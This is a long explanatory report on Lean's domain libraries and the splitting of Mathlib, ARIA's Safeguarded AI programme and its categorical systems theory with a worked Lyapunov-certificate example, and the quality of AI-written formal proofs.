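CSLib's version also treats an automaton as a transition system with extra information, so theorems about transition systems apply to it directly. A standard result is that an automaton with a choice of next states can be converted into one without choices that accepts the same inputs. CSLib's proof that the two accept the same inputs is a single line that uses the grind tactic.

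#### A clash of names

CSLib uses Mathlib's definition of a regular language, which is a set of finite inputs that some finite automaton accepts exactly. In December 2025, Mathlib's contributors were adding proofs that the complement of a regular language is regular, and so are the union and intersection of two regular languages. CSLib already contained these results under the same names. Ching-Tsun Chou pointed out the duplication in *Upcoming closure results for regular languages in mathlib* (2025). A related duplicate had already made a CSLib test build fail.

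Chou initially wanted to rename CSLib's theorems and keep them because he thought the proofs were interesting. Eric Wieser, a Mathlib maintainer, advised deleting the downstream copy of any identical statement, aligning statements that differed trivially, and renaming only those that differed substantively. Lean treats two theorems as the same if their statements are the same, whatever their proofs. Chou submitted a fix within a day. Henson explained that he would normally have handled it already but had been travelling, which shows how much a small library can depend on one person's availability.

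Using Mathlib's definition also means accepting its details. Lean sorts types into numbered levels to avoid paradoxes, and Mathlib's definition of a regular language only allows automata whose states belong to the lowest level. In *Language.IsRegular in mathlib*, Chou (2025) expected CSLib to have to impose the same limit on languages of infinite inputs. He didn't mind this limit, but a domain library's maintainers can't change such a detail without Mathlib's agreement.

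Other projects besides CSLib and Mathlib also work with automata. Langlib uses Mathlib's version for its theorems about grammars. Chou's AutomataTheory is moving into CSLib piece by piece. Liam Schilling was developing weighted automata in a copy of Mathlib when someone suggested that he consider CSLib (*Weighted DFAs and Deterministic FSTs*, 2026). Until these projects share definitions, anyone who needs theorems from two of them has to prove that their automata correspond.

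#### The proposal to move them

In December 2025, Montesi proposed bringing automata theory together in CSLib (*Move automata theory in mathlib to CSLib?*, 2025). Reviewers were covering the same subject in two libraries, and contributors couldn't easily tell whether to use CSLib's definitions or write code to connect with Mathlib's. He suggested adapting Mathlib's results to CSLib's design and then marking the old files obsolete. By 13 December, he counted five people for the move, one against and a few neutral.

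Mario Carneiro opposed it. He thought contributors could remove the duplication by moving material in both directions until the two libraries shared their definitions. In the earlier discussion that Chou had opened, Carneiro called duplication technical debt, acceptable for a short time while code is in review. He also said he still believed in a single repository that keeps different disciplines coherent. Another participant, Bryan Wang, observed that algebraic geometry in Mathlib imports ring theory, topology and category theory, and couldn't imagine the result if each had begun as a separate library.

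Montesi replied that Carneiro's plan conflicted with Mathlib's scope. CSLib builds its automata from the transition systems that Mathlib's maintainers had rejected and Carneiro would have accepted.

CSLib imports Mathlib, so Mathlib can't import CSLib, because each would then have to be compiled before the other. If automata moved to CSLib, nobody could use them inside Mathlib, either for Buzzard's automatic groups or for dynamical systems, where Yury Kudryashov expected them to be useful one day. Carneiro said that even where two areas of Mathlib look unconnected, someone usually has plans to use one in the other.

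The boundary between domain libraries can be awkward. Bolton Bailey wanted to prove that if two functions can each be computed in polynomial time, so can their composition. The result seemed to him to belong in CSLib, but Mathlib already contained the definition and the simplest example, and he found it strange to put such closely related facts in separate libraries.

Mac Malone suggested that Lean could one day support "peer" dependencies, which would let two libraries import parts of each other as long as the imports between files didn't form a loop. He said this wouldn't be a priority unless CSLib needed it. Carneiro pointed out that contributors could develop the better design in CSLib first and decide later which library should follow the other. Montesi thought he could probably accept that and took the proposal to his colleagues.

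The direction of dependence matters less for safety proofs than for automata. Pure mathematicians are unlikely to need the heating proof's certificate rule, so control engineers could keep it in their own library. But other probabilists will want the maximal inequality behind the rule. If the engineers kept that in their own library too, somebody would probably prove it again in Mathlib, and the names might clash.

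### When Mathlib changes

Mathlib's contributors constantly rename, generalize and reorganize its contents. Baanen and colleagues describe how contributors limit the disruption to other projects. When someone renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months, and anyone who uses it sees a warning with the new name. When someone moves a file, the old file stays for a while and points to the new one. Baanen and colleagues explain that without the old file, projects that import it would stop compiling, because Lean reads imports before it can issue warnings.

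These grace periods help projects that update regularly, but an engineer who returns to a proof after two years may get only an error about an unknown name. A proof may also fail even though every name is unchanged, if contributors generalize a definition and the proof relied on its earlier form. According to Morrison, Lean has no good way to warn users when a single theorem moves to a downstream library, since a message left under the old name would clash with the theorem there.

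Isabelle's developers have tools that test how a change to a library affects the projects that depend on it. Lean's developers were planning an equivalent in August 2025 but did not yet have one, so downstream projects had to find most breakages themselves. CSLib's maintainers regularly test it against upcoming versions of Mathlib, which is how they found the duplicate name in December.

Lean also changes every month. According to Reservoir (2026), PhysLean's November 2025 build used Lean 4.25.0, and by June 2026 Physlib was using 4.30.0. The maintainers moved through five versions in about seven months, almost as quickly as Lean's developers released them.

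A safety project could avoid this work by fixing its versions, as Martin Dvořák did for his thesis. Its proofs would still compile, but it would keep the old kernel. A project that fixed its versions in early 2026 would still have both bugs that Lean's developers repaired in July. It would need to recheck its proofs with a corrected kernel or an independent checker, and it couldn't use later additions to Mathlib.

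Version changes also cause trouble for AI provers. A language model learns Lean from code written over many years, so it may use a name that no longer exists or a style of proof that no longer works. The problem has probably eased since people finished moving from Lean 3 to Lean 4, but AI-written code still has to match the version a project uses. APE-Bench I, a 2025 benchmark based on Mathlib's change history, tested models on library maintenance. The models did well on small local edits and much worse on complicated ones. Models have improved a lot since then, and one that could make the complicated changes reliably would remove much of the work of maintaining a domain library.

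Domain libraries can help AI provers. *Lean4Physics* (Li, 2026) presents 200 physics problems in Lean and a supporting library, PhysLib, with a system of units. Giving the models this library raised their scores by 11.9% on average. PhysLib is unrelated to Tooby-Smith's Physlib, despite the nearly identical name.

### Could Mathlib be divided?

If separate libraries work for computer science and physics, Mathlib's maintainers might divide the rest of Mathlib in the same way. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how hard that would be. It maps the 308,129 definitions, theorems and other declarations in the library on 2 February 2026, with about 8.4 million links, each from one declaration to another it relies on.

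Mathlib groups related declarations under name prefixes called namespaces. Li and colleagues found that 50.9% of the links between declarations cross namespaces. Dividing the library by namespace would therefore turn about 4.3 million links into links between libraries. The maintainers would have to make all of these links run in one direction, and renaming a theorem could break proofs in a library that other people maintain.

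This is a good reason not to split Mathlib indiscriminately, but it is weaker evidence about whether to split off any particular subject. Many of the links lead to facts that every subject shares, such as the fact that everything equals itself, which is the second most cited declaration, with 69,580 citations. Lean also adds 74.2% of all the links automatically, for instance to record what a plus sign means in a given formula. A separate library would import these basics anyway.

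The direction of the links also matters. A theory of controllers could link to Mathlib's probability theory thousands of times and still stay in a downstream library, as long as nothing in Mathlib relied on it. To judge a proposed move, the maintainers need to count the links from the rest of Mathlib into the subject, and the 50.9% figure does not separate these from links in the other direction. Those who objected to moving automata mostly cited uses they hoped for in the future.

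Mathlib's folders are a poor guide to how to split it into separate libraries. On a scale from 0 to 1, Li and colleagues found an agreement of 0.71 between its folders and its namespaces, but only 0.34 between this human organisation and the clusters formed by the actual links. Files in the same folder may have little to do with each other, while a proof in one subject may rely on a lemma from a distant one.

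The founders of domain libraries mostly aren't trying to replace Mathlib. CSLib's maintainers reuse Mathlib's definitions and its tools for checking code, and send it the general results they prove. The two libraries compete over a few shared subjects, such as automata, and to some extent for contributors. When Bailey asked where to put his theorem, Carneiro told him it depended only on which maintainers he wanted to review it. But CSLib needs Mathlib for its mathematics, and that dependence is one-way.

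Domain libraries can supply the definitions and certificate rules that Mathlib lacks, but they inherit its other gaps. A control library for continuous-time systems would need the stochastic calculus that Degenne's project is still building, or would have to provide a narrower version, as Coelho did. None of the three projects set out to serve control engineers, who would probably have to start their own library. They could import transition systems from CSLib and thermodynamics from Physlib, but only in versions that work with the same version of Mathlib. They could then move to a newer Mathlib only once both libraries supported it.

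## What is ARIA's Safeguarded AI building?

An engineer who takes transition systems from CSLib and thermodynamics from Physlib still has to work out how to join them in one model. Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme run by the UK research agency ARIA, is developing a language for joining such models, along with software to store them and check proofs about them. The programme started in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027, and its plans have already changed a great deal.

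### The 2024 plan

The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper that set out guaranteed safe AI. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs to make powerful AI safe to use. ARIA's original thesis, published in early 2024, proposed a "gatekeeper" for this purpose. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) compares the powerful AI to a genie in a box. People give the genie a precisely stated problem, and the box releases the answer only after checking that it is acceptable.

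ARIA planned to divide the work among three groups. Mathematicians and programmers would build the modelling languages and the proof checker. A single organisation would develop the machine learning, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes as one major research effort. ARIA (2025) set aside £18 million for this work in a call for proposals the next spring. Application teams would then try the gatekeeper on problems such as balancing energy networks and planning clinical trials. Nine of these teams had funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

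### What ARIA cancelled

ARIA abandoned the £18 million machine learning award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and he expected to reject every applicant. When he told colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. ARIA redirected the money to the languages and software, Ammann reports in the second thesis.

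The theoretical work seems to have narrowed at about the same time. ARIA had funded many teams to design mathematical formalisms, which David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was supposed to integrate. By November 2025 all but a few teams had left the main project and could do whatever they wanted, according to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by the mathematician John Baez. Baez was an outside observer and apologised in advance for any errors. In August 2026 the web page of Ammann's programme listed 22 theory projects and marked 15 as active. That is more than a few, but teams could perhaps keep their funding after leaving the main project.

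ARIA then changed the programme's applications. The original demonstrations were meant to show that a gatekeeper was a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This strategy assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this wrong. It cancelled a planned second round of applications to physical systems, though existing projects could finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

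### Why cybersecurity came first

Dalrymple wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner. He also pointed out that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical industries. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send signals that once travelled along dedicated wires.

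In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues for verification by pointing to the limits of repairing bugs one at a time. AI models that find bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install every repair, which can take a long time. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set a precedent between 2012 and 2017 by funding verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers failed to break. Kathleen Fisher, who led that work, is now ARIA's chief executive.

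Ammann's programme gives a more theoretical reason in its May 2026 call for proposals. An attack made purely by sending bits through wires can succeed only if code does something its designers did not intend. If a specification covers every possible behaviour and the code provably meets it, such an attacker has nothing to exploit. The argument does not cover phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. The programme estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

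This environment is much easier for a verifier to model than a building full of people. A proof about a firewall may need no stochastic calculus, but it does need an exact description of the processor, and manufacturers often publish only hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. A focus on cybersecurity therefore reduces the need for general mathematics more than the need for domain definitions.

The call offered £20 million for three to six teams of developers and one team of attackers. The developers work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers spend one week of each cycle trying to break what the developers have built. Ammann's programme has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and is backing them with £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

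The programme's main theoretical document was apparently unpublished in late August 2026. Baez reported that Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci and others were supposed to write a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026. In August the programme's web page still described a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages as an intended output. In *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, a talk at the Topos Institute on 27 August, Nachmany (2026) still cited a 2025 paper for the underlying theory.

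### A common substrate

Consider a refrigerated store for medicines that spoil above 8 degrees. An engineer would probably describe different parts of it in different ways:

- A differential equation gives the temperature inside the refrigerator.
- A Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one and chance, describes breakdowns and repairs of the compressor.
- A Petri net tracks the stock. It has places, such as "cold store" and "hospital", and tokens that stand for batches. A transition such as "deliver" removes a token from one place and adds one to another.
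- A hybrid automaton describes the thermostat. It has two modes, cooling and idle, with a different differential equation in each and rules for switching between them.

The safety question is how likely a hospital is to receive a batch that has been too warm, and answering it involves all four. An engineer with four separate tools would have to transfer results between them by hand and could easily omit an assumption.

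Ammann argues that choosing any one of these languages for the whole programme would limit what people could use it for. She wants a common substrate in which people can define all of them and combine them as needed. It should handle infinitely many states and even infinite-dimensional ones, such as a complete temperature profile along a pipe. It should also cover both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. An engineer who knows only that the variance of a disturbance lies between 0 and 0.01 has Knightian uncertainty about the variance.

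The planned result is a reference definition of the languages, with their exact meanings, operations for combining models, a format that supports version control, and a library of theorems about how models combine. Ammann compares the most ambitious form of this goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases. Codd's theory lets a hospital and a bank use the same database software without sharing any definitions of patients or accounts.

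#### What "categorical" means

Ammann is betting that category theory can provide this substrate. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C. The grouping of a longer chain doesn't affect the result, and every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing when combined with another arrow. In the medicine store, "temperature" and "alarm signal" could be objects, and a sensor that turns temperature into an alarm signal could be an arrow.

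Category theorists prove theorems from these rules alone, so the theorems hold for anything that obeys them. Petri nets, electronic circuits and hybrid automata look different on paper, but Ammann points out that each is a collection of objects related under specific rules. Baez thinks general, abstract mathematics appeals to programmers because software based on it is more flexible and easier to verify.

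Generality has already caused some difficulty in practice. CatColab is modelling software from the Topos Institute, whose UK branch ARIA largely funds, and it represents each model as a category or a similar structure. In *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, a design note for CatColab, Patterson (2026) observes that many quantitative models, including systems of ordinary differential equations, can't usefully be seen in this way, and proposes adding models that are merely sets with some structure. The differential equations engineers use most therefore do not fit automatically into software designed around categories. This doesn't refute Ammann's bet, because differential equations can still be the parts that a categorical theory combines.

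### The double operadic theory of systems

The theory for combining parts comes from Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. The philosopher David Corfield, whom ARIA also funds, put it "at the centre of our approach" in Corfield (2025), in *Category-theoretic systems theory*. Libkind and Myers don't offer a single definition of a system. They ask each field to supply its own, and to specify four further things:

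- an interface, which is everything about a system that its surroundings can affect or observe
- interactions, which are patterns for connecting interfaces
- a rule that turns an interaction and some component systems into one larger system
- maps, which compare one system with another

Suppose a boiler heats a room. The boiler's interface takes in variations in its gas supply and exposes the temperature of its water. The room's interface takes in the water temperature and exposes the air temperature. An interaction connects the boiler's output to the room's input, and applying it to the two models gives a model of a heated room. This model has its own interface, so an engineer can use it as a component in a model of a whole building.

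An operad is a collection of such patterns. Each pattern combines several parts into one whole, and patterns can nest inside one another. The word "double" refers to the maps, which earlier operadic theories handled only in a limited way. The detailed generator model from the discussion of CSLib has two running states, one for each fuel tank. If its valve works, a map can send both to the single running state of the simple model. Libkind and Myers require maps to fit with interactions, so an engineer who simplifies several components can obtain a map from the detailed building to the simplified one if the simplifications are compatible at the connections.

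How systems combine depends on their kind. Differential equations and Markov decision processes combine by feeding one system's outputs into another's inputs, Petri nets by sharing places, and some physical models by sharing variables. The medicine store requires joining a Petri net to a differential equation, which presumably takes another step to translate one into a form compatible with the other.

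Libkind and Myers also acknowledge that the behaviour of the parts doesn't always determine the behaviour of the whole in a usable way. Each useful case needs its own theorem, which they call a compositionality theorem.

### Two components and one certificate

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for safety certificates. It builds on a method that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985, in which the designer of each component states assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. If the boiler is guaranteed to supply water between 55 and 65 degrees, and the proof for the room relies only on the water being between 50 and 70, the two proofs can be combined without analysing the whole system from the beginning.

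Capucci and Myers noticed that a component with a proof has nearly the same form as a component without one. They can therefore treat certified components as systems and combine them, along with their proofs, by the usual rule.

Yes-or-no guarantees aren't enough for stability, which concerns how quickly disturbances die away. Here engineers use a Lyapunov function, a certificate that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. A component with Lyapunov function φ is certified if

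rate of change of φ ≤ α(input) − φ + λ(φ), and γ(output) ≤ φ.

The function α measures how much the input can disturb the component, and γ gives a guarantee about the output. The function λ, called the slack, measures how much of the natural decay of φ is already allocated. For the certificate to prove stability, r − λ(r) must grow from zero without limit as r grows, which ensures that some decay is always left over.

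Let x be the deviation of the boiler water from its set temperature, y the deviation of the room, and a the disturbance from the gas supply, all in degrees. With time in hours, take

x′ = −x + a and y′ = −y + 0.5·x.

For the boiler, choose φ₁ = x². Its rate of change is 2x·x′ = −2x² + 2xa. Since 2xa is never more than x² + a²,

rate of change of x² ≤ a² − x².

This certifies the boiler with no slack. Its assumption is α₁(a) = a² and its guarantee is γ₁(x) = x². The same calculation for the room, with φ₂ = y², gives

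rate of change of y² ≤ 0.25·x² − y²,

so the room's assumption about the water is α₂(x) = 0.25·x².

To connect the two, the engineer needs a slack κ that covers the room's assumption using the boiler's guarantee: κ(γ₁(x)) ≥ α₂(x). The function κ(r) = 0.25·r does this exactly. Capucci and Myers's theorem then certifies the combined system with the sum of the two Lyapunov functions:

rate of change of (x² + y²) ≤ a² − 0.75·(x² + y²).

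The connection uses up a quarter of the decay, leaving three quarters. If the gas disturbance never exceeds 4 degrees and both temperatures start at their set values, x² + y² can't exceed 16/0.75, or about 21.3. The room therefore stays within 4.62 degrees of its set temperature, inside the 5-degree limit. The bound is loose, because the water can't deviate by more than 4 degrees or the room by more than 2.

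Now suppose a larger radiator changes 0.5 to 1.2. The room's assumption becomes 1.44·x², which is more than the boiler's guarantee can cover, and the check fails. The real system is still perfectly stable. If the engineer doubles the boiler's certificate to 2x², its guarantee doubles too, and the same argument gives

rate of change of (2x² + y²) ≤ 2a² − 0.28·(2x² + y²).

So a failed check may mean only that the certificates are incompatible. The theorem shows how to combine compatible certificates, but someone still has to find them, and the people who write separate components may have to coordinate.

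The paper's example has a small error in the condition on κ, which uses α₁ where the general definition requires α₂. Lean would probably have caught it, since α₁ applies to the first component's input and the condition concerns the signal between the two components.

The Lyapunov result covers systems without randomness, so it can't yet produce the 1% guarantee for the original heated room. Capucci and Myers plan to extend their framework to supermartingale certificates, which can produce it. They also leave practical software to later work.

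### Storing and checking the proofs

Ammann's reason for not relying on existing software is that "today's proof infrastructure was designed for humans." Mathlib, for example, consists of text files that people write and review. Ammann expects many AI agents to work on one model in parallel and to produce proofs perhaps several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

In her design, a database stores models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so an agent can look up every theorem about the refrigerator without reading source code. When a certificate fails, agents can retrieve the counterexample and use it in their next attempt. Each agent works on its own copy and sends its changes to the others later, so it doesn't have to wait for a network or for another agent to finish.

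The database would also check proofs when it saves them. Suppose one agent learns that visitors come and go more often than expected, and raises the variance of the disturbances in the heated room from 0.01 to 0.02. The bound rises to 24 × 0.02 / 25, or 1.92%, which breaks the 1% limit, but another agent uses the old 0.96% bound in a proof about the whole building. Ordinary version control would merge their work because they edited different pieces of text, whereas Ammann's database would identify the violated constraint.

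A Lean project's automated tests would also find this conflict, by recompiling the files that depend on the change. Ammann hopes the database will be faster, because it would recheck only what a change affects and run many checks in parallel. Agents that make thousands of attempts an hour would benefit far more than a person who submits a few pull requests a week.

A faster checker would also be new, so people would have to learn to trust it. Even Lean's kernel had been in use for years when its developers fixed two serious bugs in July 2026. In her letter in SoTA Letters, Ammann suggests proof checkers as a target for the cybersecurity teams because the checkers' soundness will matter even more once AI produces proofs on a large scale.

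### Who writes the domain libraries?

The planned core of Safeguarded AI is a language for defining theories of systems such as power grids and hospitals, plus theorems about combining those theories. Unlike an applied version of Mathlib, it does not include ready-made theories of these systems, just as SQL has no built-in concept of a patient. The application teams have to supply the definitions.

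The clearest example is SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. According to Ammann's programme, they interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and looked for the most promising uses of the programme's methods. They are now working with industrial partners.

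Category theory couldn't have replaced those interviews. The engineer in charge of the medicine store needs to know who may release a batch that has been too warm, and whether a delayed lorry keeps its refrigeration running. People in the industry know these things, and a mathematician reviewing the formal definitions would have little chance of noticing an error in them.

The change of direction left less room for such projects. The cancelled second round would have funded more work on physical systems, while the eight new projects concern software and hardware security. ARIA considered extending a few of the original application projects, but the programme is unlikely to produce a library of heating systems or power grids for control engineers soon.

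### What must still come from general mathematics

The programme contributes most to the certificate rules, among the layers of the heating proof, because theorems such as Capucci and Myers's are what an engineer needs to reuse. It also provides a language for the domain definitions, and its applications supply some of those definitions. Its software should help to find and store certificates.

The programme still needs the general mathematics. The boiler calculation uses the derivative of a square, the existence of solutions to differential equations, and a theorem that turns a bound on a rate of change into a bound on temperature. Capucci and Myers take the link between Lyapunov functions and stability from the control theory literature, where Eduardo Sontag and others proved it on paper. If there are random disturbances, the proof also needs the probability theory used for the heated room.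 Mathlib already has much of this mathematics. If ARIA's database uses its own format and checker, someone will have to translate these theorems or prove them again.

Ammann doesn't say which she prefers. Her thesis doesn't mention Lean or Mathlib, but it lists proof assistants, which have small trusted kernels, among the technologies the programme can build on. The cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models produced verified code for 27% of the Lean tasks and 82% of the Dafny tasks. In her letter, Ammann mentions that the team behind Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a file always restores the original. These examples concern AI's ability to write proofs and don't show where the programme will get its measure theory.

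The programme is therefore less of an alternative to Mathlib than its ambitions suggest. Its theorists work mostly on a layer that Mathlib's contributors have little reason to build, and they could in principle import everything below that layer from Mathlib.

### Can ARIA finish it, and will anyone use it?

Baez thought integrating the original formalisms "would be a huge job". In a comment on Baez's August 2025 post, Capucci called the work "next-gen control theory" and said that much of it meant combining existing things, with most of the innovation in doing all of it at once. ARIA has moved the £18 million into tools and, by Baez's account, reduced the number of formalisms, which should make integration easier.

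Time is a tighter constraint than money. The software teams were hired to implement the theory. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA*, their funding call offered 27 months for the infrastructure, with a decision after 12 on whether to continue. If the reference definition is late, the teams will have less time to build on it before the programme ends.

Ammann writes in her letter that formal methods remain "a specialist's instrument", mainly because proofs have required so much time and expertise. She expects AI to reduce both. To encourage adoption, ARIA offers the cybersecurity teams introductions to infrastructure operators, help with licensing or founding companies, and possibly more money if a product is ready for wider use. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on the open-source tools, which would make the models better at using them.

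These measures may help the cybersecurity products more than the common substrate. Ammann invites the teams to use whatever AI and tools they can get, so a team could verify a firewall in Lean or Isabelle without using the new language. Eight successful products would be strong evidence for AI-assisted verification, but would provide little evidence about whether engineers need a categorical substrate.

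Nobody has yet taken responsibility for upkeep after 2027. Ammann's list of open questions for the programme includes who will maintain the tools, write documentation, set standards and attract contributors. So far, her answer is to make the tools open source by default and hope that researchers and companies will build on them. Mathlib's move to Lean 4 shows how much work upkeep can involve. AI agents may take over some of this work, but people would still have to decide which changes to accept.

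Domain libraries may have a better chance of being maintained where somebody can sell the results. HASH, for example, has a commercial reason to keep its supply-chain models up to date as long as customers pay for them. But application teams may keep some of their work proprietary, and another safety project might then have to repeat the 80 interviews.

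## Can AI-written proofs fill the gaps?

Autoformalization is the automated translation of informal mathematics into checkable code. If AI systems could do this for any textbook on request, it would matter much less whether mathematicians want to write applied foundations, or who pays them to. Pure mathematicians want it too. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) says he can't yet state in Lean most of the theorems that interest him, let alone prove them. New mathematics appears faster than people can formalize it, so he thinks libraries will never catch up without automation. In September 2025 he estimated that sustained help from AI could make Mathlib comprehensive enough for many core areas of mathematics within five to ten years.

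Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out that systems which translate one theorem at a time rely on definitions already in a library such as Mathlib. Where no library covers the field, most of the work is building the missing theory. Formalizing Kepler's conjecture about stacking balls took 11 years, even though it is a single statement, because people had to build the supporting definitions and lemmas. Min and colleagues think AI can dramatically speed up such efforts.

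### Sphere packing

The most prominent test so far also concerns balls, this time in eight dimensions. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that a certain lattice gives their densest arrangement, and in March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that after nearly two years the contributors had a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math Inc, then used both to complete the proof in five days, which brought the code to 80,000 lines. The code was later compressed to 60,000 lines.

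According to Avigad's *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), Math Inc then used Gauss to verify the related result in 24 dimensions without further input from the team. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, puts the code for both results at 200,000 lines. Hariharan and colleagues, one of whom works at Math Inc, do not say how much the computing cost.

Lean's kernel has checked the eight-dimensional proof, but it can't check that the theorem is about packing balls. That depends on the few definitions in the theorem's statement, which people wrote before Gauss began. A packing is a set of centres at least some fixed distance apart, its density is the share of space the balls fill over larger and larger regions, and the theorem equates the highest possible density with that of the lattice. Someone who has read these definitions can trust the result without reading the remaining tens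 of thousands of lines. Hariharan and colleagues are still investigating whether Gauss followed the blueprint's argument throughout, but a different valid argument would establish the theorem just as well.

The code is much harder to reuse than to trust. Gauss wrote many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them, and repeated the same patterns where a person would have written one reusable lemma. Some of its proofs are hundreds of lines long, while others prove that 4 = 2 + 2 or a special case of something already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues found it easier to generate the proof than to cut it from 80,000 lines to 60,000, and they are still cleaning it up.

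Many people who formalize mathematics were unhappy about the episode. Avigad calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem and the participants had wanted to understand it better and build libraries for later work. Bessis adds that Math Inc took the credit for being first, leaving little reward for whoever cleans up the code. He quotes Patrick Massot, who advises young people to choose less glamorous projects that AI companies are less likely to ruin. If Massot is right, AI could weaken the incentive to build good libraries while supplying more proofs.

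Avigad's judgement applies less to safety proofs. People commission a safety proof because they don't know whether the system is safe, so a correct proof is valuable even if it is ugly. An engineer who needs Itô's lemma once can use a proof of it that no mathematician would want to read.

### Measuring AI-written proofs

Sphere packing is one project, and Gauss has presumably improved since. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives broader and more recent evidence by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. Aryal compiled all 96 projects against the same version of Mathlib and measured the proof objects that Lean checks.

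One measure of reuse compares the steps a proof saves with the steps it could save. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps with every repeated piece written out each time, but would take 500 if its author proved each piece once and referred back to it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of that possible 500-step saving, which would leave 635 steps. OpenAI's achieve 31%, which would leave 845. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which generate long proofs regardless of who calls them. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures are 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI.

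Aryal also found many intermediate claims that serve no purpose. Reusing an intermediate claim usually shortens a proof, but 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

Mathlib's reviewers have asked contributors to tidy their proofs, so the comparison is partly between edited and unedited work. It still suggests that the faults in Gauss's code are common. These faults don't affect whether a theorem is true, but they make a library slower to compile and harder to repair when its dependencies change.

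### Mathlib's rules on AI-written code

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but the Lean community asks them to say which tools they used and how, because AI makes different mistakes from people and reviewers can look out for them. Contributors must also understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. According to the guidance, those who can't are leaving the real work to others, and their contribution may have negative value.

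According to the guidance, AI-written code was still far below Mathlib's standards in March 2026, and bringing code up to standard requires writing Lean by hand. This passage was still in place in early June. Aryal's results, from the autumn, give little reason to think AI-written code now meets the standard without editing.

Newcomers learn to write good Lean by having their work reviewed, and the Lean community believes this education is often more valuable than the contribution itself. Because reviewers never have enough time, many refuse to review work unless a human wrote it.

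An engineer could therefore use AI to generate a theory of stochastic integrals in a week, but would still have to learn the theory well enough to defend each definition before adding it to Mathlib. AI increases the supply of proofs, but reviewer capacity was already the main limit on Mathlib's growth. AI might also help with review. Joseph Myers has suggested writing detailed instructions for AI systems to handle the more mechanical parts, as people have done for the Linux kernel.

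### The "sloplib" debate

Myers made his suggestion in a discussion about abandoning Mathlib's standards altogether. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) imagined a copy of Mathlib that AI systems would extend, repair and keep up to date. Its proofs might be ten times as long as an expert's and its definitions poorly supported, but every proof would be complete. Many maintainers were horrified by the idea, but Buzzard couldn't give a coherent argument against it, so he wanted to know why it would fail. He stressed that he wasn't proposing to build it.

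Buzzard's work on Fermat's Last Theorem needs a lot of theory about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. He pointed out that AI can't solve problems in some advanced areas of number theory because nobody can state them in Lean. He guessed that about 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area of mathematics, and that sloplib could supply them in months rather than years. Engineers could argue the same about control theory.

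Some objections were about computing. Anne Baanen expected that compiling the huge files would take many powerful machines. Myers suspected that the tenfold waste would recur at every level, so a result resting on n layers of theory would take 10ⁿ times as much code. Alex Kontorovich thought that further AI agents could shorten the proofs, find better abstractions and put everything in the right file, and that the result might then be no worse than Mathlib.

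AI systems prove theorems about Mathlib's definitions, which come with carefully designed lemmas, but Rémy Degenne wondered how well they would do with definitions that another AI had written carelessly. Markus de Medeiros, who co-wrote SampCert, had seen something like this in Iris-Lean, a Lean version of a Rocq framework for verifying concurrent programs. Someone had used AI to get far ahead of the main translation effort, building each stage on the last. Some early stages looked reasonable, but the later ones were full of enormous proofs, and the code was about ten times as long as the original. De Medeiros planned to redo the work himself rather than repair it.

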